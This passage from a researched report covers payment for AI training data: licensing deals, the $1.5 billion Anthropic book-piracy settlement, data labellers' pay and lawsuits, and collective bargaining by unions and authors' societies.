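| Musicians and small labels to European AI music firms | €0.30–2 a track | Direct payment |
| Video makers to OpenAI and Meta | $1–4 a minute, about $5m in all | Direct payment |

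The News Corp deal was still the largest disclosed licence when Quartz drew up its list.

News Corp also owns HarperCollins, so the same company gives book authors half the proceeds from one AI licence and its journalists nothing from another. Copyright law explains most of the difference. In the United States, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their job, whereas book authors usually keep some claim on their work and license it to a publisher. HarperCollins therefore had good reason to ask its authors before licensing their books for AI.

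Reddit's volunteers have copyright in their posts, but the site's terms let the company reuse what they write, so they get none of the money from its data licences. Jia and colleagues say that Reddit had "banked" $203 million from these licences by early 2024, but according to Quartz this was the total value of contracts running for two to three years, so most of the money had yet to arrive. Reddit's filing for its stock market listing counted about 73 million daily users, so an equal split of Google's $60 million a year would have given each of them roughly 80 cents.

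Reddit is selling access to new posts. A developer may believe that it can lawfully copy public posts, but it still needs a reliable feed of new ones, which Reddit can shut off and an individual poster can't. Companies also win a buyer's trust more easily than individuals do. As *The Economics of AI Training Data* explains, a developer has to examine data to judge it, and can then copy it. Unlike a blogger, a large publisher can show samples under a contract it has the lawyers to enforce, and can vouch that it has the right to sell.

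Shutterstock comes closest to having a regular system for paying large numbers of contributors. Its chief executive expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024, up from $104 million the year before. *The Economics of AI Training Data* describes contributors' compensation as "partial" and gives no typical payout, but Freepik's prices suggest it might be small. At 2–4 cents an image, a licence for a photographer's 1,000 pictures brings in $20 to $40, of which a 30% share would be $6 to $12.

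Most of the news licences that Jia and colleagues found pay a flat fee. As far as the public terms show, contributors get nothing more if the developer trains another model on the same articles or earns more from them. Quartz reports that this is changing. Some publishers now earn money each time an AI system fetches one of their pages to answer a question. Reddit wants a price that rises as its posts become more valuable to AI answers, and the AI search company ProRata gives publishers half of the revenue from its search product. These payments look more like the return on an asset, but most of them are for fetching pages, when the system can record which page it opened. Training leaves no comparable record of which pages an answer drew on, for the reasons that make contribution scores unreliable.

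### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to contributors came from a lawsuit. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was *fair use*, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he found that this didn't excuse Anthropic for acquiring millions of books from pirate websites. He then let the three writers sue on behalf of other rights holders whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Before the case reached trial, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

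The money pays for pirated copies and not for training, because the group's claim covered only piracy. In return, rights holders give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files unless it is legally required to keep them as evidence. The settlement gives it no licence to use the books in future.

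Of the millions of pirated books, 482,460 qualified for payment. A book needed a standard identification number and a US Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or fall within three months of publication. Some authors were ineligible because their publisher had never registered the book. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors in that position, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the largest US writers' organisation.

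Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then rights holders had claimed 440,490 books, or 91% of the list, compared with a claim rate of about 10% in a typical class action. The figures below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) and exclude interest.

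| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500.0m |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6m |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6m |
| Reserve for running the settlement and other future costs | $18.2m |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | $0.045m |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377.5m |
| Per claimed book | $3,127 |

Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the class's lawyers lowered their fee request from 25% of the settlement fund to 20% and then to 12.5%, or $187.5 million. The judge thought even this would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. She instead awarded 3.75 times their ordinary hourly bill of $27.1 million, which came to 6.8% of the fund. The reduction added about $195 to the payment for each book.

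For trade and university press books still under contract, the author and publisher split the $3,127 equally by default, and co-authors share the authors' half. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back keep all of it. Textbooks have no default because their contracts have no standard rule for dividing damages, so authors and publishers have to work out a split from each contract. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the head of the Textbook and Academic Authors Association complained to the court that this process burdens authors more than publishers, who have greater resources.

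The first payments, due in late November 2026, are $2,203.56 a book and cover only books whose claimants agree on the split. People who can't agree can take their dispute to a neutral official appointed by the court, whose decision is final. Later payments will follow because Anthropic is paying into the fund in instalments. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, estimates the second payment at about $930. Anthropic's last deposit is due within 30 days of its stock market listing, which took place in mid-November, so the rest of the money should reach the fund before the end of December. In August, two groups of lawyers seeking a share of the fees and a rights holder who objected to the terms filed notices of appeal.

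Rights holders withdrew 1,802 books from the deal, and a group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits. The law allows up to $150,000 a book for deliberate infringement, so they could win far more than the deal pays, but they could also win nothing.

The settlement pays $3,000 a book, whether a bestseller or an obscure monograph, which avoids having to measure what each book added to a model. The amount is based on the law on damages, not on a book's value for training. The court found it generous compared with the usual minimum award of $750 a work, given the risk of losing at trial. On Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought its copies would owe nothing beyond their price. The settlement is therefore poor evidence of what authors could earn from licensing, although the amount happens to be in the same range as the $5,000 a book that Microsoft paid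 HarperCollins.

The settlement is better evidence about the cost of paying very large numbers of people. The reserve for running it is about $41 a book, a little over 1% of the payment. The $9 a head in the earlier monopsony example would cover less than a quarter of that. Books are also unusually easy to trace. More than 170 publishers supplied contact details, and the administrator delivered notices to potential rights holders for 99.5% of the titles. Most training data has no such records. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that over 70% lacked licence information and that more than half of the listed licences had errors.

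### Whether authors have a right to charge

US courts have not settled whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, one of them Judge Alsup, found fair use for AI companies, though one of the two said that such copying will often be illegal. The main ruling since then came on 29 September 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by using summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the larger question remains open. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*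 (Authors Alliance, November 2026). Alsup's ruling, in a case against Anthropic, is narrower than the company implies. Its deputy general counsel told the Associated Press that the ruling showed "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law" (Fortune, 2026). But the Authors Guild points out that the ruling applies only to the three named plaintiffs, because the wider group's claim concerned piracy.

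If higher courts agree with Alsup, sellers will be able to bargain only by controlling access, through paywalls, contracts and feeds of new material. That would suit Reddit and News Corp much better than a novelist, since anyone can buy a copy of her book. If the courts decide that training needs a licence, she could refuse to grant one, but she would still have little bargaining power, like any single contributor.

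### How concentrated the money is

Five sellers (News Corp, Shutterstock, the academic publisher Informa, Tempus and Reddit) account for 82% of the $677.3 million that Jia and colleagues counted. Counting only one year of the News Corp deal lowers the total to about $477 million and the five sellers' share to 75%. Some of this concentration comes from the sample, since large listed companies must disclose large contracts to their shareholders.

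The Anthropic settlement was worth more than twice as much as all those disclosed deals combined, and it spread the money far more widely. But a flat payment per book still gives the most to companies that own many books. The academic and trade publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about bad publishing practices, estimates Bloomsbury's half of the payments at about $21 million, assuming $1,500 per title. An author with one Bloomsbury book gets about $1,560.

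Publishers could reply that contributors benefit indirectly, because a publisher with more money can pay its staff better and commission more work. For example, OpenAI's agreement with the news company Axios funds local newsrooms, and *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its revenue from AI deals. Payment through publishers also reached some authors who might otherwise never have heard of the Anthropic settlement, because a publisher's claim form could name them.

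But companies don't usually raise wages because of a windfall. They pay what it takes to keep their staff, and selling a licence to old articles doesn't get a reporter better offers elsewhere. Much the same is true of investment. If hiring another reporter would have lost money before the deal, it still would afterwards, unless the publisher was short of cash or its next fee depends on new reporting. The reply is therefore fairly plausible for a struggling newspaper whose licence comes up for renewal, and much less plausible for a profitable company that sells its archive for a flat fee.

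Many contributors have no wage that a deal could raise. Reddit, X and Yelp don't employ the people who write their posts and reviews, and academic publishers generally don't pay researchers for journal articles. Those three sites and two academic publishers, Informa and Wiley, received about 30% of the disclosed total. Wiley's authors couldn't opt out of its AI deals, whereas Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors asking whether they wanted to opt in.

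Neither survey tracks pay or staff numbers after a deal. A fair test of how deals affect them would compare publishers that signed early with similar ones that didn't. If News Corp divided the whole $50 million a year it gets from OpenAI equally among its roughly 24,000 employees, each would get about $2,000 a year. The former employees and freelancers who wrote much of the archive would get nothing.

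## Records of what paid data workers earn

Licence fees go to whoever owns a collection, but AI companies also pay people to make new data to order, usually through intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. These workers already supply data as labour, so their earnings are the best evidence of what the wage approach yields.

### The tasks

The simplest job is labelling. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day watching pornography and noting what happened in every frame. Other labellers tag photos or check text. Raters judge a chatbot's answers, for example on whether they follow instructions and strike the right tone.

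Automatic checking works for computer programs but not for judging whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write the tests, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature. A copywriter might invent a user request, write an ideal answer, and list everything that makes it ideal. Each task takes hours. Other experts build practice problems. In December 2026 Mercor offered geophysicists $80–90 an hour to design tests based on real mineral exploration data, according to the AITraining.jobs listing *Geophysics Expert*.

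Firms also record people doing physical work, such as drivers who deliver for Amazon, but usually as a by-product of a job those people already have.

### Pay in Kenya and the United States

In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyans who labelled toxic text for OpenAI earned as little as $1.32 an hour, a figure that the legal scholar Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, uses to open her argument about workers' data. Ordinary labellers in Kenya probably earn no more today. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on 57 Kenyan data workers, whom the pay researchers surveyed together with a workers' group, the Data Labelers Association. Men had earned about $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer, and women about $170. At 45 hours a week, which WageIndicator gives as the average, $200 a month is about $1 an hour. (Anyone who split those hours between several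 platforms would have earned more per hour than that.)

The men's higher total may come partly from longer hours. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women but only 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, which doesn't legally apply to these workers. Only two men in ten, and no women, earned enough to cover living costs plus the internet, electricity and insurance that self-employed people have to buy for themselves. Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month on activities such as training and looking for tasks. The sample is small, and many workers feared losing their jobs when the survey took place.

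American labellers and raters earn much more per hour but have some of the same problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Someone who works the median week and waits eight unpaid hours earns less than $12 an hour overall.

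AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that conditions in the two parts of the world are similar. They seem right about insecurity and unpaid time, but $15 is about fifteen times the pay implied by the Kenyan survey, and lower living costs probably don't make up for the whole difference.

Experts earn the most. The table gives the median hourly rates that AITraining.jobs found on the best- and worst-paying platforms on 4 December 2026, across all the places where the platforms hire.

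| Kind of work | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Work in English | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Some of each gap arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Skill therefore explains only part of the pay, and a lawyer who doesn't compare platforms could earn much less than they otherwise would.

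Scarcity can also disappear. In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, a Kenyan who joined the platform Remotasks in 2020 recalls earning $10–20 an hour at first, enough that he quit his other job. His pay per project then fell as more people signed up, although he was presumably getting better at the work. The same could happen to experts, since many of them need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

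Buyers can also set a minimum rate, and Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers. At that rate, a full-time labeller in Nairobi would earn over $3,000 a month instead of $200. The gap suggests that pay in Kenya is low more because workers lack alternatives than because AI companies can't afford to pay more.

### What the intermediaries keep

Intermediaries rarely disclose what the labs pay them. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's contract with Sama, the firm behind the $1.32 wage. According to The Standard's *Labeling the unbearable*, Sama reportedly charged about HK$100 (US$12.80) an hour for each annotator, who received about HK$12 (US$1.50). Workers therefore got about 12% of the price, though Sama also had to cover managers, offices and equipment from the rest.

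Expert platforms charge AI labs the worker's hourly wage plus a markup, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data*, which puts Mercor's revenue at $450 million a year. The size of the markup isn't public. When Mercor was still a recruiting business, its first client paid $500 a week for a developer and Mercor kept roughly 30%, according to Contrary Research.

About 30,000 experts work through Mercor each week. Dividing its revenue among them gives about $290 a week each, and if Mercor still keeps 30%, the average expert gets about $200, or four hours' pay at $50 an hour. The revenue figure may be older than the headcount, in which case the true average is higher, but it would probably still be far below full-time pay at the hourly rates.

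Mercor's owners have done much better than data workers. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025, which made its three founders billionaires in their early twenties.

### Work that stops overnight

凤凰网 profiles Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her work in content marketing to AI and then answered an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to Mercor, where she joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and checklists for a client whose name no one would tell her. She liked the work and thought the pay was good. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project one Sunday evening, with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

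Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a big project for Meta and dropped thousands of contractors, then offered some of them similar work for less money. They had been analysing videos from platforms such as Instagram and had expected the project to last until December, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. In Kenya, more than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies see no value in his experience.

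AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* explains that Kenyan outsourcing firms can also cut costs when work runs short by putting people "on the bench". While benched, they get no pay but must stay available, so they can't easily take another job.

### Lawsuits and organising

In the United States, the main legal dispute is over whether data workers are employees. Steve McKinney, a former worker for Scale AI, sued the company in December 2024, alleging that it recruited people by promising $25–40 an hour and then used algorithms to cut or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). A second worker, Amber Rogowicz, sued a few weeks later and put her effective pay at $15 an hour, a dollar below California's minimum wage at the time, according to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Second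 Employee Wage Lawsuit*. In her complaint, she said that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five, partly because time spent on training and reading instructions didn't count.

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is especially hard for Scale to meet because it sells labelled data. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A judge has given preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by a law firm that represents workers in such cases. No court decided whether the workers were employees, so other platforms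 can keep treating theirs as contractors, at the risk of being sued. The settlement is less than a tenth of one per cent of the roughly $14 billion that Meta paid for its stake in Scale.

Mercor faces a similar suit in Texas on behalf of more than 30,000 workers (Koo 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June 2026 the company asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, a private process outside the courts (Morse 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, workers will probably have to bring their claims one at a time, and few lawyers will take a dispute over a few hundred dollars.

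In Europe, workers can also use privacy law. On 27 October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over Outlier, its platform for AI trainers. Noyb alleges that the platform tracks workers unlawfully, uses invasive biometric checks and fails to answer requests to see the data it holds (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). Winning would give workers more control over their data but wouldn't raise their pay.

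Kenyan workers can't use the California law, and Ajunwa notes that US courts generally presume American labour law stops at the border. They have organised instead. The Data Labelers Association signed up 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 1,100 by June 2026. Its officers credit publicity with some improvement, because the outsourcing firm CloudFactory now offers three- or six-month contracts on new projects. But the association has little power, as its dispute with Scale's platform Remotasks shows. Labellers say the platform suddenly locked them out in March 2024 while still owing them money. Scale told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for all completed tasks. In October 2025 the association was still considering whether to sue.

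A strike in Nairobi would not worry a buyer who can move the work to another country, as Meta's departure shows. Experts have more bargaining power, but they work alone at home, on projects that may last a week, and often don't know who the client is.

### Employees as a source of data

An employer that records its staff gets training data without hiring anyone. Meta announced its keystroke recording programme in April 2026, telling employees that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief looked forward to AI agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, and staff understandably worried about their jobs.

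By early June the petition had won Meta's workers the option to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta didn't stop the programme until about 22 June, after the data leak. Business Standard adds that participation would be optional if the programme returned, and that Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data. The dispute was over consent and privacy, and none of these reports mentions a demand for payment.

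The law gave Meta's staff little protection. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Ajunwa told Reuters that US federal law puts essentially no limit on workplace surveillance.

### Ajunwa's "captured capital"

Ajunwa calls the data that employers extract from workers, with or without their knowledge, *captured capital*. It is "captured" because people who need a job can't really refuse, and "capital" because the firm can profit by using or selling it. As an example of use, she cites the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Investigators made the emails public, and developers used them to train early versions of assistants such as Siri. Workers' data is also sold. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows* that researchers at three US universities found that common workplace monitoring programs passed workers' personal data to hundreds of brokers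 and technology companies.

One objection is that employers already own what employees produce on the job, under the copyright rule that lets a newspaper license its reporters' articles. Ajunwa answers that this rule covers finished products, whereas captured capital is a record of the process. That is a fair point about keystrokes, but copyright treats emails and computer code as finished works. And even if copyright doesn't cover keystrokes, they don't necessarily belong to the worker. She also relies on California's privacy law, but that gives workers control over their data, not income from it.

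She proposes three remedies and gives objections to each:

| Remedy | How it would work | Ajunwa's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Data as a stake in the firm | Workers elect a data council at each firm, which bargains over what the firm collects and how it uses it | Individual stakes may be impossible to value; councils may lack expertise and settle for quick money |
| Licensing | Workers in a sector license their data together, as the actors' union has done for voices | No union covers most of the workers affected, and few unions cross borders |
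| Guaranteed income | The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, asks member states to tax firms that plan to automate, and a fund supports displaced workers worldwide | Hard to win support for, and no good national model exists yet |

A data council would have suited Meta's employees, who could then have objected before the recording started. It would do little for Katya, whose job lasted a few days, or for labellers at an outsourcing firm that a client can drop. The guaranteed income is the only one of the three that would clearly reach workers in Kenya, but it needs the most international cooperation. It would also pay people for losing their jobs, not for their data, so someone who kept her job while her data trained a profitable model would get nothing. A tax on planning to automate seems easy to avoid by not announcing any plans.

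### Certain wages and uncertain profits

Pay for data work depends largely on how hard the worker is to replace. It ends when the task does and gives the worker no claim to later income from the data. Workers may also be making themselves easier to replace. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36% of the workers thought they were training AI to do their own jobs.

The case for wages is that they don't depend on whether the model succeeds. Suppose a doctor can earn $9,000 for 50 hours' work, or take $4,500 and a share that will pay $20,000 if the model does well. If the model has a one in four chance of doing well, the second offer is worth $9,500 on average, but three times out of four she earns half the plain wage. A doctor with a good salary might take the gamble. Katya, who needed a deposit for a flat, would have been foolish to take it. Investors can bear the risk much more easily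 because they can spread their money across many companies.

The security of wages is a good reason not to replace them with shares. But data workers' wages are less certain than this argument assumes, because workers are often paid only for the tasks that a platform offers and accepts. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one person says they earned $20–30 on Outlier, but the platform suspended their account before paying them anything. Paid waiting time and a guaranteed number of hours would provide much of the security that the argument attributes to wages.

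The argument also doesn't rule out paying a share on top of a decent wage, as many technology companies do for their engineers. A firm might respond by cutting the wage, but it couldn't go below a legal minimum if the workers counted as employees. Scarce experts could perhaps negotiate such a deal themselves, but labellers in Nairobi, who haven't been able to get paid for the hours they spend waiting, would need someone else to require firms to offer it.

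## Cases of collective bargaining over AI training

Since 2023, unions and authors' societies have bargained collectively for better terms on AI training. They have won several rights to be consulted but, so far, very little money for the use of their members' work in training.

### The case for selling information together

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from an old problem in economics. Competition pushes the price of a product towards the cost of making one more unit, and copying information costs almost nothing. People who pay to discover something can therefore earn their money back only if something holds the price up, such as copyright, secrecy or a dominant position in the market. The difficulty of using information also used to help, because even when a report was public, somebody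 had to find it, read it and work out its implications.

AI removes much of that difficulty. Suppose a local newspaper spends months investigating a leaking landfill. Copyright protects its wording but not the facts, and a chatbot can give anyone the facts in other words. Next time the newspaper might not investigate, or it might sell its findings privately to an investor. Vincent and colleagues expect both responses to become more common. They also expect volunteers to stop contributing to open science and free software if the main result is to enrich a few companies. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", the firms with the most money are best able to exploit everything that is public, and keep growing and merging until a handful dominate the economy.

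One proposal is for a trusted body to hold some information on behalf of its members, keeping it neither secret nor fully public, and release it to AI companies on negotiated terms covering pay, permitted uses and reporting. Writers, scientists and journalists would set up these bodies sector by sector and block the ways developers now get the material without asking. Researchers would improve estimates of what data is worth so that negotiators could recognise a bad offer. A body might also let everyone except the market leaders use its material freely.

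Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first is ordinary regulation, but they think AI companies have the political influence to weaken it and governments would struggle to coordinate across borders. The second is open AI models that anyone can download, but they argue that closed models may stay ahead, and that even a free model is most useful to people with the money to exploit it. They concede in a footnote that organised sellers could become a harmful cartel themselves.

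The argument about prices works best for facts, which a competitor can lawfully restate. It is weaker for a novel, because nobody else can sell the same one, and copyright can keep its price well above the cost of a copy. The paper also includes no measurement of how much new work AI has discouraged, and its extreme case is speculative. Closing off the routes to free material would also harm researchers and ordinary readers, who use many of them.

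### A quarter of the income at *Le Monde*

Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* have one of the clearest claims on AI money anywhere, because they get a quarter of what the paper earns from AI deals, including one with OpenAI.

The journalists' leverage came mainly from the law. Since 2019 France has let news publishers charge online services for reusing their articles, and it entitles journalists to an appropriate and fair share of that money. Publishers are supposed to agree on the share with their staff. The journalists therefore didn't need to threaten a strike to establish that they were owed something, and the talks could focus on how much.

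The value of the OpenAI deal isn't public. If AI deals brought in €4 million a year and 500 journalists shared a quarter of it equally, each would get €2,000. Unlike a fixed bonus, that payment would rise if the newspaper negotiated a better licence. Reporters at the many newspapers without an AI deal would get nothing from the same arrangement.

### Hollywood writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers University's School of Management and Labor Relations. The contract that ended the strike regulated how studios could use AI in writing but barely addressed training. Fortune (2023) reports that studios thought it too early to deal with AI and wanted to wait until 2026. The studios remained free to train AI on scripts they owned, and writers kept the right to argue that this exploited their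 work.

Actors also struck in 2023 and won rules on *digital replicas*, computer-generated copies of a real performer. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, left AI training for later. It said in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that it could return to the subject if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

Both unions renegotiated in 2026. The writers wanted a fixed way of sharing the money when a studio licenses scripts to an AI company, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. They didn't get one, but a studio must now notify the union in writing of such a licence and, if the union asks, meet to discuss it (WGA, 2026). Under the contract, the discussion will include "remuneration, if any".

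Under the wording that WGA published, a studio must give notice only when it licenses scripts to an unaffiliated company, receives payment for them, and the licence is for training a publicly available commercial system to create new material. A studio that trains its own model owes no notice under this clause. Amazon owns a film studio and also develops AI models, so it could apparently pass scripts from one division to the other without triggering the clause.

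The Guild told members that these meetings would let it negotiate compensation, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. The Guild can ask for payment, but the studio only has to discuss it. American union contracts normally rule out strikes until they expire, and this one runs until May 2030. The contract also adds at least $321 million to the writers' health fund, of which $280 million is new money from the companies. So the Guild had bargaining power in 2026, but it won no guaranteed payment for training.

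Actors approved their own four-year contract on 4 June. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90% of those voting were in favour, on a turnout of about 19%. The terms differ sharply according to how a producer uses AI, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows:

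| What the producer does | What the contract requires | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a replica that the actor already had | The actor's consent | At least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Uses an invented AI performer in a human role | Notice, bargaining and proof of "significant additional value" | No set fee, but an arbitrator can award damages |
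| Licenses filmed performances to an outside AI developer | Written notice and a meeting on request | None set |

SAG-AFTRA considered demanding that producers who used an AI-generated performer pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, because such performers were still hypothetical for them. The union hopes that arbitration will deter producers instead, since it expects a case to take about a month, which could disrupt filming. However, the contract doesn't define "significant additional value".

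The pattern in the table fits the economic models. A producer who wants a copy of one particular actor has nobody else to buy it from, so a minimum price holds, but a developer that wants thousands of hours of people talking can use almost any actors. The training clause is also limited because the unions bargain with studios rather than AI developers. A strike stops new films, which hurts a studio much more than it hurts a company training a model on old ones. If the developer never asks for a licence, the notice clause doesn't apply.

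### Music and authors' societies

Songwriters have collected fees through societies for more than a century. A restaurant that plays music can't sign a contract with every composer, so it buys one licence from a society, which shares out the fees. Several European societies have tried to extend this system to AI.

STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched a licence for AI training in 2025. Developers pay a mixture of fees and a share of revenue, and must use third-party software that tries to trace which songs influenced an output. The first customer was Songfox, a Swedish start-up, so the sums reaching members are probably still small. STIM's only leverage was that it could offer a lawful catalogue to a developer that wanted one.

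In 2024 GEMA, the German music rights society, proposed that generative music services pay 30% of their net income, with further payments when people later use the generated songs. A society can't impose such a price on a developer that thinks it needs no licence, so GEMA also went to court. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the rights in the lyrics of nine German songs, which its models had memorised and could reproduce. The ruling strengthens GEMA's position, but it came from a court of first instance. Because it depended on memorisation, it gives less help to a songwriter whose work shaped a model without being stored in it.

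In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency, which already sells photocopying and scanning licences to schools and businesses, announced an AI training licence in 2025. It developed the licence with the societies that represent authors and publishers, for rights holders too small to negotiate alone. *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes*, a blog post by the content distributor Newstex, also describes a scheme by Publishers' Licensing Services, one of those societies, to help smaller publishers take part in AI licensing. The Copyright Licensing Agency has the advantage of already knowing many of the people it would have to pay, but it has no way to make a developer buy a licence.

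### Users who tried to take their posts back

People who post on platforms have had the least success. In May 2024 the programming site Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some users deleted or defaced their most popular answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Under the site's rules, users publish their answers under a licence they can't withdraw, so they had no right to stop anyone who followed its terms from using them.

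In June 2023 volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit's forums to the public in protest at the company's plan to charge outside apps for access to its data. Reddit justified the charges partly on the grounds that AI developers were using its posts for free. It warned that it could replace moderators who kept their forums closed, and most forums reopened within weeks. Reddit kept the charges, and in 2024 it signed its $60 million-a-year deal with Google.

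The Reddit moderators were mainly defending the apps they liked, not striking for a share of training income, but their protest is still fairly good evidence about how such a strike would work. Simulations of data strikes assume that users can withhold their data, but Reddit and Stack Overflow held the copies and controlled who could edit them. The moderators could only withhold their daily work, which did disrupt the site until Reddit threatened to find other volunteers.

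### When organising breaks competition law

Competition law bars photographers from agreeing on a price, just as it bars petrol stations. American law exempts unions of employees, but the exemption generally doesn't cover the self-employed. To bargain collectively over AI training, creators would need both the right to negotiate as a group and ownership of their work. Television writers are employees, so they can strike, but the studio usually owns their scripts. Novelists usually own their books, but they take a legal risk if they agree with each other not to license them below a certain price.

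Vincent and colleagues think this may be the most basic obstacle. They want competition authorities to say clearly that groups of information producers may bargain with AI companies, and they suggest that American states might also be able to protect such groups.

A collective licence can be legal without an exemption from antitrust law. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a music society's blanket licence wasn't automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because songwriters remained free to license their songs directly. But that freedom also limits the society's bargaining power, because an AI developer that disliked the price of the blanket licence could approach songwriters one by one.

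The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gives US farmers an explicit antitrust exemption to market their produce together through cooperatives, although the agriculture secretary can intervene if a cooperative raises prices unduly. RadicalxChange wants a similar "safe harbor" for training data, under which qualifying groups could negotiate jointly with big developers and go to binding arbitration if talks stalled. It argues that when buyers are few and sellers are scattered, a ban on organising protects the buyers' monopsony instead of competition.

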